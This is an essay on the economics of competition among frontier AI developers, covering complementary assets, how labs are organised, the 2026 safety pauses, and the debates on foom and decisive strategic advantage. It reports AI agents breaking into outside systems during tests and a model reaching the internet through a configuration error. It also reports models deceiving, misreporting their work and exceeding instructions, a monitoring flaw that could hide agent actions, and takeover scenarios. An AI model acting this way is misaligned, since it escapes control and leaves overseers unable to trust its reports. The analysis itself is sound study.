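A developer with many users might also gain from their data. Search engines do, because each click helps show which result was useful. The benefit for a language model is less clear. Developers usually promise not to train on business customers' data without their consent. Conversation records also often lack a reliable way to tell whether the answer was right, which is what reinforcement learning needs most. Coding is a partial exception, because programs can be checked with tests.

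Some of the value of heavy use goes to rivals. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, a group that probably includes AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers (distillation). For the first nine months of the year, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If much of this revenue came from distillation, Anthropic was being paid by companies that were using its models to catch up.

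### Who profits from a model that others can copy?

The economist David Teece asked in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) why companies that invent a product often fail to make money from it. He argued that profit depends on how easily competitors can imitate the invention and on who owns the *complementary assets*, which are the things needed to sell it successfully, such as factories, distribution, a sales force and customer support. When imitation is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns those assets.

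Teece's best-known example is EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI was not well placed to provide them in the United States. Better-placed competitors copied the technology. EMI lost its lead in the American market within six years of entering it and had left the business by the eighth year.

Teece also distinguishes generic assets, which anyone can buy on ordinary terms, from specialised ones, which the inventor needs and cannot easily replace. An inventor can rent a generic asset without giving up much profit, but the owner of a specialised asset can demand a larger share.

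AI models are fairly easy to copy by Teece's standard, since followers match them within months. Older companies control much of the distribution. Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds in 2025, and 48% through its cloud partners in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies, which also supply its compute, may prioritize their own needs or those of other developers they have invested in.

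Teece's theory fits where the money has gone so far. Anthropic spent about 59% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure and had no operating profit, while owners of scarce chips could charge high prices. Compute should be close to a generic asset for a developer whose software runs on several kinds of chip. During a shortage, though, the owners of compute have much of the bargaining power that Teece expected owners of specialised assets to have.

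Anthropic has some power over its suppliers too. It has promised its three main cloud suppliers at least $276 billion. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so either would damage its own investment by depriving the company of compute. Anthropic also keeps control of its prices by contracting directly with customers who buy through the clouds.

A company can profit from AI without having the best models, however. Microsoft and Amazon own compute, sales forces and millions of business customers, yet their own models trail. Complementary assets affect who leads only if their owners spend the profits on better models and know how to build them. Google is the clearest case of a company with everything on Teece's list and a model near the front, but it shares the frontier with two companies that rent compute from it.

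### Will the market concentrate?

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj apply Teece's ideas to generative AI. They expect a concentrated market because a few large companies control the complementary assets and can restrict newcomers' access to them, which would leave newcomers in subordinate roles. They suggest the best hope for open competition might be a "rogue" technology giant that gives its models away to weaken its rivals.

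Their prediction has been partly right. A handful of companies own most of the compute, and the newcomers depend on them. But Anthropic and OpenAI hardly seem subordinate when investors value each at more than $1 trillion. Meta looked like the rogue giant in 2024 but has since moved towards closed models. Chinese developers now release most of the strongest open-weight models.

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra reach a similar conclusion from the costs of making a model in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). A developer pays the high cost of training a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers for any number of tasks, so a larger company can spread that cost over more sales. According to Anthropic's accounts, for example, its compute for research, training and internal use cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 36% of revenue. A rival with half the revenue would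 have had to spend 73% of it to match that amount.

Korinek and Vipra consider two ways competition could weaken. One developer could get so far ahead that others cannot catch up, or companies could use their control of one stage, such as chips or cloud services, to gain an advantage in another. They also describe fierce competition among the leading developers, which was still the case in late 2026. The high cost of training seems to have limited the number of serious competitors but not yet determined which of them will lead.

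### Spending more than customers pay

OpenAI shows how long a developer can stay near the front without covering its costs. In the third quarter it lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, by an adjusted measure that leaves out some expenses. That was down from $1.50 in the second quarter, but the total loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion because costs grew by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only about $3.3 billion. The first $11 billion of its new funding round would cover one more quarterly loss of that size.

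OpenAI's losses may prove a good investment if the spending produces a lead that customers will pay for. Its president says that businesses now provide most of its revenue, so it is competing directly for Anthropic's main market. But OpenAI needs about $11 billion from investors every quarter, so it could fall behind if they lost confidence, even if its research was going well. Google could withstand a loss of investor confidence for longer.

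Large sums have not been enough to secure a lead. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and the total later reached $86 billion, more than Anthropic initially raised in November. Five months after the listing, Musk still described SpaceX's next model as worse than Anthropic's.

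## What difference does the organisation make?

SpaceX had money and chips without having the best model, so something else separates developers. Part of it may be organisation: whom a company hires, which experiments get chips, what it publishes and when it releases a model. Outsiders see little of this, and the evidence comes mainly from the histories of a few companies. These histories are weak evidence because people pick the cases after they know who won, when almost any habit of the winner looks like a cause. A better test would choose developers by how they were organised and then see how they did.

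### Google

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, led the field in training programs to play games by reinforcement learning. Its AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in March 2016. In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by a team at Google, introduced the Transformer. Google therefore had an early lead in two of the components that today's models depend on. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google didn't announce a model it presented as GPT-4's equal, Gemini Ultra, until December 2023.

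DeepMind's lead in games helped it little in language, because reinforcement learning there needs a strong pretrained model to work on. When the reasoning models of 2024 combined reinforcement learning with pretraining, OpenAI still released one first.

One explanation for the lost lead is that Google had two large AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, which trained separate language models. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and that the best balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Within a week, Google's other researchers announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, or 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model with about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. That model would also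 have been much cheaper to run. The example is not conclusive, because OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3 in 2020 without having two rival groups.

Google was also cautious about releasing products. It demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not open it to the public. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google faced more reputational risk than a start-up and had to be more conservative. This caution explains why Google had not released a chatbot like ChatGPT, but it doesn't explain what Google released the following year. If Google had been holding back a model as good as GPT-4, it would have had strong reason to release it in the spring of 2023. Instead it released Bard, which most reviewers thought weaker than ChatGPT.

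Google's decision to publish the Transformer, which others blame for the loss of its lead, explains how OpenAI could catch up but not why Google fell behind. OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used the design, a year after the paper came out, but Google had the same design and had known about it for longer.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis. The merged group announced Gemini less than eight months later, and in November 2025 it took first place on Epoch AI's general index. The merger may well have helped, but ChatGPT had given Google a reason to hurry and spend more however its researchers were organised. We therefore can't tell from the timing how much of the progress was due to the merger and how much to pressure from ChatGPT.

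Google's uneven record in 2026 is harder to explain by how it is organised. It led Epoch AI's index for two weeks from 19 February. It then released no closed model above its cheaper Flash range for more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It released four models in the seven weeks from 30 September. One of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on four of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' general index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The merged organisation was three years old by then, and Google had entered the year with a quarter of the world's AI compute. The timing of its training runs and releases probably explains more of these swings than the merger or the compute.

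By 18 November Google was third on the index with 61 points, behind OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)). It had also caught up in coding, where it had long been weak. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 59 on a separate index of coding agents, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 58. Neon cost about half as much per task as Opus.

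How far Google has recovered depends on the tests used. At the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on one index. Four weeks later, on the new version of that index, Argon scored 50 and Astra 57.

### Meta

Meta's capital spending was $72.2 billion in 2025, more than a third of its revenue. Much of that pays for computers that choose posts and advertisements rather than for language models. Still, Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of that year was only $2.3 billion.

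In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models to a poor reception. It had entered a version tuned for conversation on the voting site Arena, where it came second, but the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the benchmark results a little and that Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun is not a neutral source, since he had by then left to start his own company and thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. The Arena results do support his claim about the benchmarks.

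Zuckerberg responded by spending more and changing the people in charge. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered a few researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the division but spared the small new group that trains its main models. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4.

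Meta's position in late October was respectable. Its Muse Wonder was nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the general index and one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Muse Wonder also beat Carbon on a test of office work. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was 15 points ahead of Muse Wonder.

Llama 4 is good evidence that money isn't enough. Meta's recovery is much weaker evidence that management had been the problem, because Meta changed its leaders, researchers, structure and budget at almost the same time. It also bought the new management, at a price few other companies could have paid. Meta seems to have got a second attempt because it had the money, and that attempt took about ten months from the Scale AI deal to a released model.

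Some recovery was also likely whatever Meta did. Models from one developer differ widely in how well they perform for the compute used, so the successor to an unusually bad model will usually be better even if nothing else changes. Because companies tend to reorganise after a failure, reorganisations tend to look as if they worked.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had perhaps 200 researchers when it released R1, its copy of OpenAI's reasoning method, in January 2025. The company grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, and the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it. In his 2024 interview with 36Kr, Liang said that any researcher with an idea could use the company's chips without approval, and that there was no fixed limit on how many. If the idea looked promising, management assigned more people and compute to it.

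Liang's best example is a method called latent attention. When a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and this store takes up scarce memory. Latent attention keeps a compressed version instead. Liang said it began as one young researcher's personal interest and took a team several months to get working. According to DeepSeek's 2024 report on its V2 model, the store is 93% smaller than in the company's previous large model. A smaller store lets a developer serve more users with the same chips, which matters most to a company that can't buy more.

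DeepSeek's results may owe as much to its shortage of chips as to the freedom of its staff, since a company with few chips has to use them efficiently. The founder's account also resembles the stories that successful companies tell about themselves. Other small laboratories probably had equally relaxed rules and produced nothing memorable, but we hear less about them because their founders are rarely interviewed.

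By late 2026 DeepSeek was well behind. Its V4.1 Flash was among the strongest models that anyone could download, but it scored 32 on the general index, while Carbon scored 59. DeepSeek's model was still much cheaper to use, as a task on Carbon cost about 13 times as much. Moonshot was closer to the leaders, with a score of 46. The older tests had hidden part of the gap. When Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index to private questions or hidden answers in October, the gap between the leading closed model and the leading model from an open-weight developer widened from 3 points to 12.

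### Who gets the chips

The experiences of Google and DeepSeek seem to support opposite conclusions about sharing compute. David Luan, who held senior posts at OpenAI and later at Google, described Google Brain's system on the podcast *Latent Space* in 2024. Researchers received credits to spend on chips, and anyone who wanted a very large training run had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work. At OpenAI, managers could decide to put much of the company's compute into one model.

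Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and a decisive experiment needs 5,000. If twenty teams each control 500 chips, none of them can run it, although the company has twice as many as it needs. A manager who can reassign the chips solves that problem but may choose the wrong experiment and waste most of the company's compute. DeepSeek tries to avoid both problems by letting staff use chips freely for small tests and having leaders decide on large ones. At DeepSeek and OpenAI, somebody could concentrate the chips when it mattered.

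Dividing the researchers also has a disadvantage. In Bostrom's model of key ideas, ten researchers who share everything have a 25% chance of finding all three ideas that a project needs. If they are split into two teams of five that share nothing, the chance that at least one team finds all three falls to 12%. This is the best theoretical argument for Google's merger. However, the model assumes that everyone is already looking for the right ideas. When two groups disagree about what to look for, one may be right where the other is wrong, and a merger gives up some of that protection.

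### Recruitment, secrecy and size

A company can lose its advantage when a few people leave. All eight people who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. One of them, Noam Shazeer, started the chatbot company Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire him. Fourteen people wrote Meta's first Llama paper, and Business Insider counted only three still at Meta in May 2025. Those departures came before Meta's hiring campaign and may help explain why Meta needed one.

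Researchers like to publish, and a company that forbids it may find them harder to hire. Liang gave this as a reason for DeepSeek's openness. He expected a closed model's advantage to be temporary and saw his team as the advantage rivals couldn't copy. Google DeepMind has moved the other way. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. That is longer than most of the measured gaps between the leading developers, so a delayed paper should help rivals much less, though they can still hire the people who wrote it.

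Growth makes coordination harder. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system OS/360, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need training, and everyone has more people to talk to. A team of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people form 45 pairs and 100 people form 4,950. Companies avoid most of these conversations by dividing the work, but then they need managers to fit the pieces together. An AI company's staff may also grow faster than its supply of chips. If it doubles its researchers but not its compute, each researcher has half as much compute for experiments.

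### Bostrom on loyal workers

Large organisations should benefit from their size, but they lose some of that benefit to bureaucracy and to what economists call agency problems, which arise because employees have their own aims and the employer can't watch them all the time. Trade secrets are hard to keep for the same reason. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that these problems limit any AI project that people run.

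He suggests that an AI system that did the project's work could avoid much of this, because its parts need not have goals that differ from the whole system's. It would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe. It could also grow with less waste and keep its discoveries secret for longer. Both would strengthen a frontrunner, and the secrecy would make it easier to pursue a plan without outsiders knowing.

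The AI agents of 2026 were not perfectly loyal parts of an organisation. After some of its models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" (Anthropic). OpenAI now monitors its agents' work, which takes an estimated 20% or so of the computing power used by the work itself, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This is an agency cost in the economist's sense, but it goes on computing power instead of managers' salaries. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research still found a flaw in the monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards.

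This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which was only that an AI's parts *need not* have aims of their own. But it means a developer must solve the problem of controlling AI before gaining the advantage he describes. His argument about secrecy is weaker for AI that a company sells. A rival can't hire a model away, but it can buy access and train its own model on the answers. A thief who copies the model can use that one copy to create as many AI workers as they can run.

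### The pauses of 2026

Frontrunners can also choose to give up some of their lead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work for safety reasons, which offers a small test of how far a delay sets a company back.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them execute code or reach the internet, then restored this work gradually. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but said other research continued under stricter controls.

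Despite the delays, OpenAI took first place on Epoch AI's index with GPT-6 Astra, two points ahead of Anthropic's best model, as Lee reported. OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of agents attack its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October.

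During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The cancellation harmed OpenAI less than it might have, because the company already had a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, within a point of the top of Epoch AI's index.

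Anthropic's slowdown was less clearly a pause. After the incidents it disclosed in July, it stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Most of these tasks had resumed by 31 August, but some were still waiting for review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave some pretraining researchers safety work. Product teams stopped developing new features (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). But Gizmodo points out that this reassignment began in early April, so the July incidents can't have caused it.

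The table shows each company's best public score on Artificial Analysis's general index in the weeks that followed.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| Mid-November | 65 | 57 | 60 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

(Google's extra point in mid-November comes from a small revision of Carbon's score, not from a new model.)

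Neither company lost its place among the leaders. Anthropic finished first, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI returned to second place on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. That was two to seven weeks after it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was third for part of that time, possibly because of the cancellation. The new model was no better than GPT-6 Astra on coding agents.

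It isn't clear that the wait produced a better-behaved model either. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where Jain had found the cancelled model lacking. Since OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell how much it improved on GPT-6.1.

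These scores could not have shown the effect of such short pauses anyway. OpenAI's two pauses totalled 25 days. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is about one point of progress, while the uncertainty in a single model's score is about three points. OpenAI could have lost more progress than this, since the security work also delayed research outside the pauses, and some of the effect may appear only in models it has yet to release. The two companies also slowed down within weeks of each other, which would have protected their positions relative to each other but not to Google.

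A longer pause would be easier to see. At the same rate, a six-month pause, the delay in Bostrom's example of final safety work, would amount to about seven points on the index. In late October, only three points separated the first and fifth models.

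## Could one project pull ahead by improving its own tools?

Leads among the main AI developers have been short, partly because rivals can copy or buy much of what the leader has. A developer might avoid this by keeping its best tools to itself and using them to build better ones. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, along with whether AI systems could trade knowledge. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

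### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson observes that people use some tools to improve others. Engineers use computers to design chips, for instance, and better chips make better computers. When these cycles are short and their links are strong, a whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while. Hanson thinks these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth of the world economy.

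He then imagines a company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for millions of dollars to push a promising set of tools through such a burst. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements and use them to make its own developers more productive. It would stay closed until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. With so much to gain, even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but Hanson asks what would convince anyone that the chance was even that large.

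The closest real case he knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people improve the tools themselves, and he then led a skilled team that worked on the plan for years. In 1968 the team showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was far ahead of everyone else in what was arguably the most powerful technology of the century. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools.

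Hanson doubts that Engelbart failed because he lacked a few key insights. In *Friendly Teams*, one of the 2008 posts, he suggests that it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. Most tools also need thousands of small insights. These usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, which a small team working in private does not have.

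Engelbart's project is weak evidence because it is only one case and an imperfect test. He never tried to keep his inventions secret or claimed that his team could take over the world, and his funding ran out before the plan was finished. His case better supports the narrower point that a team can see where a technology is going years ahead and still not be the one to develop it that far.

### Yudkowsky's reply

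Yudkowsky agrees that Engelbart would have failed as UberTool. His explanation is that the tools fed back too weakly into the work of improving them. He measures the feedback with a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Suppose an improvement raises a team's productivity by g, and each gain leads to another gain k times as large. If k is below 1, the total is

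g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k)

If each gain leads to another k times as large, a first gain of 50% grows to 62.5% in total when k is 0.2, and to 500% when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The size of a team's first gain therefore matters much less than k.

With many useful tools, one improvement does little to help produce the next. Yudkowsky's example is an optimizing compiler, a program that turns other programs into fast machine code. It can process its own code and perhaps become 50% faster, but a faster compiler doesn't find better ways to speed up programs, so the gain comes only once. He thinks Engelbart's tools had a similar weakness. Cutting and pasting text on a screen is much easier than retyping a page, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into dealing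 with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

Yudkowsky admits that he is inferring a lot from a single paper, so this is weak evidence about what Engelbart believed. But Demirer and colleagues found the same mechanism among programmers, whose AI tools raised coding activity far more than they raised the number of finished releases.

Yudkowsky's other explanation is that Engelbart's team depended on the rest of the world. If a company makes only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%. Engelbart needed chips and electricity from other companies. A company that keeps its tools secret can't use them to improve its suppliers' work, so its gains can compound only through its own work. Building its own chips and power stations would have been very expensive for Engelbart's team, and Yudkowsky doubts that even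 doing so would have raised Engelbart's k above 1.

He thinks the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the intellectual work now done outside. Hanson sees no reason to treat this case differently, and asks why a small team of AI minds should succeed where UberTool would not. Neither expects ordinary software to give a small team a runaway lead, so they disagree more about AI than about tools.

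### Hanson's fifteen factors

Hanson also asked what determines how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others, using firms that make lawnmowers or mobile phones as examples. He identified fifteen factors, which fall into four groups. The last column of the table shows which factors mainly concern algorithms, code or the know-how behind them.

| Group | Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | Software? |
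|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Competitors have unequal resources | Wider | No |
| Resources | Past wins help a firm win again | Wider | No |
| Resources | A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Wider | No |
| Resources | Firms work longer or spend more before anyone compares results | Wider | No |
| Design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider | Yes |
| Design | Competitors share standards and design features | Narrower | Yes |
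| Leakage | Firms learn about each other's work | Narrower | Yes |
| Leakage | Laws prevent firms from sharing | Wider | No |
| Leakage | Firms own shares in each other or have similar deals | Could be either | No |
| Markets | There are more competitors | Narrower over second place, wider over the average | No |
| Markets | Firms need inputs from each other | Narrower | No |
| Markets | Antitrust rules limit the winner | Narrower | No |
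| Markets | Each firm can find its own niche | More firms survive | No |
| Markets | Demand is sensitive to quality | A small margin matters more | No |
| Markets | Customers want the product that others use | Quality matters less | No |

Only three of the fifteen are mainly about software, partly because Hanson was thinking about products in general, but most of the other twelve apply to AI too. Anthropic buys compute from Google, a competitor that also owns part of Anthropic, so Google benefits when Anthropic does well. American export controls work in the opposite direction, as a legal barrier that keeps Chinese developers short of chips.

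If firms' quality follows a bell curve, the better of two firms leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average and is 0.56 above the average firm. With ten firms, the best leads the second by only 0.54 but is 1.54 above the average firm. A crowded field therefore tends to have a small gap between the top two firms and many firms well behind them, much like the AI industry in 2026.

UberTool's plan is to work for a long time before anyone compares results. AI developers release models every few weeks or months, so rivals can often see what works and respond. A developer that improved its models privately for several years would prevent this, but it would also miss what it could learn from customers.

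Hanson doubted that AI depends on a few crucial design choices. He said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another (quoted in Katja Grace's notes on Bostrom's book). That view looks weaker since the Transformer, which accounts for most of the algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But Google published the design, so the Transformer did not give Google a lasting lead.

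Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list but left out others, including how differently the competitors are built and whether any of them wants a superior position. The most important of those left out is *recursivity*, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes how the competitor is built. Yudkowsky thinks recursivity and the advantage from past wins together explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AI systems would gain more from past wins than teams of people with tools.

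The idea does add something to Hanson's list, because better tools can speed up a project's work much sooner than reinvested profits can. A shop that sells more may take years to save enough to open a second shop, while a programmer who fixes a slow compiler can use the faster one the same afternoon. AI developers have both fast and slow feedback loops. Better code for running experiments can help the next day, but a better model usually has to wait for another training run, and more compute can take over a year to arrive.

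Hanson expects the next great innovation to spread more evenly than the oldest ones. The form of life we descend from seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but far more groups survived the arrival of farming and industry. He thinks this is mainly because information now leaks more easily, helped by shared standards.

### Christiano's 10,000-fold objection

In his dissent in Grace's notes, Paul Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar project would need about a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world. He added that a small group with better technology has a strong reason to sell or lease it, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In a war, a country might withhold its technology for fear of helping the enemy, but countries would then form alliances and share within them until only a handful of blocs remained. Anyone who expects AI to be different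 therefore has to explain what is unusual about it, and the main candidate explanation is a sudden jump in productivity.

If a billion dollars' worth of work were done 10,000 times as productively, it would produce $10 trillion of output, or roughly an eighth of the world's output in 2014. Christiano himself says that would still be only a modest share.

A commenter called diegocaleiro thought the requirement too strong and gave three reasons. The project might only need to outmatch part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It might steal wealth faster than the world produced it. It might also aim for less than domination, such as the power to stop competition from pushing humanity in a direction nobody wants.

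Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. As for theft, he thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which also takes a lot of money and equipment. He thought a government would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize everyone else's. He did not think the more limited power would matter much.

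He took one route more seriously: a sudden change in what is valuable. If AI research quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But the change would have to surprise nearly everyone, or investors and governments would buy their share beforehand. By late 2026, investors valued two AI developers at more than a trillion dollars each and governments were restricting chip exports, so a surprise on that scale had become much less likely.

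Other readers pointed to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. The Spaniards had help from disease and from local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes forecasts about AI, answered that an AI system could find human allies too. This is a fair reply to the claim that small groups never win, but it means the outcome depends on politics as well as productivity.

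Christiano's number also depends on the project's size. Anthropic's operating costs were running at about $70 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the same $10 trillion, it would need a gain of about 140-fold rather than Christiano's 10,000-fold, or around 200-fold after allowing for growth in the world economy since 2014. The requirement has fallen mostly because investors and customers have put far more money into AI. But they have funded OpenAI and Google on a similar scale, so the frontrunner now has to stay ahead of several projects as large as itself.

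Christiano restated the case for gradual change in 2018 and has since taken over from Hanson in arguing that side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that even he sees about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capability.

### How a short lag becomes a wide gap

A follower does not have to fall further behind in time for the gap in capability to grow. If capability doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

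2^(L/T)

A project with a three-month lead is 1.19 times as capable as its follower if capability doubles every year, and 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. If growth speeds up, a three-month lead that is a slight advantage in one decade could be overwhelming in the next.

Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence*, in the chapter that Grace summarises. If progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose capability takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the previous one. A follower that stays three months behind has 84% of the leader's capability after 12 months, 50% after 21 months, and 21% nine or ten weeks after that.

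Yudkowsky doubts that a one-week lead would be decisive even in a more extreme race, with a hundred groups trying to build microscopic machines that copy themselves. He cites one estimate that such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But he gives two reasons for his doubt. First, the winner would still have to design weapons or some other means of control. Second, a machine can make 50%, 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need an expensive chip from outside. By the time one country can make the whole machine, others can probably make most of it, so no country gains a sudden advantage.

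All of these calculations take the lag as given. Whether a follower stays three months behind when progress speeds up depends on where the extra speed comes from, a point Kokotajlo at first overlooked.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that even then there is at least a 30% chance that a single project gains the ability to take over the world, whether or not it uses that ability.

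Kokotajlo argues from military history. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. He concludes that a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been decisive at several points in the past 300 years. If progress runs 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it runs 100 times faster, about four months should be. The 30-year figure is a judgement, and Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian.

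Kokotajlo then has to show that one project could get that far ahead. In his model, each project can use the ideas others make public as well as those it keeps to itself, so the project with the most private ideas is ahead of every other. It doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as critics had objected it would. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its lead in ideas grows.

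To pull ahead this way, a project has to keep its improved tools to itself. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research, because they depend on people and institutions that will not speed up as much. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but technology leaks much more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. Kokotajlo also thinks a project could run on money from investors, a parent company or a government for about five years without selling its best work.

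The last of these assumptions has become harder to defend for independent companies. Anthropic held $131 billion before its listing. At the company's costs in the third quarter of 2026, that would have lasted less than two years without sales, or somewhat longer if it stopped serving customers. Kokotajlo's example of a company that lives without profits was DeepMind, whose parent, Google, paid for its losses. Google could still afford to support such a project for years.

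One number in the argument also seems wrong. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and the frontrunner's one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. That lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast. A three-month lead, which is closer to what the public record of 2026 shows, would fall short even at 100 times the speed.

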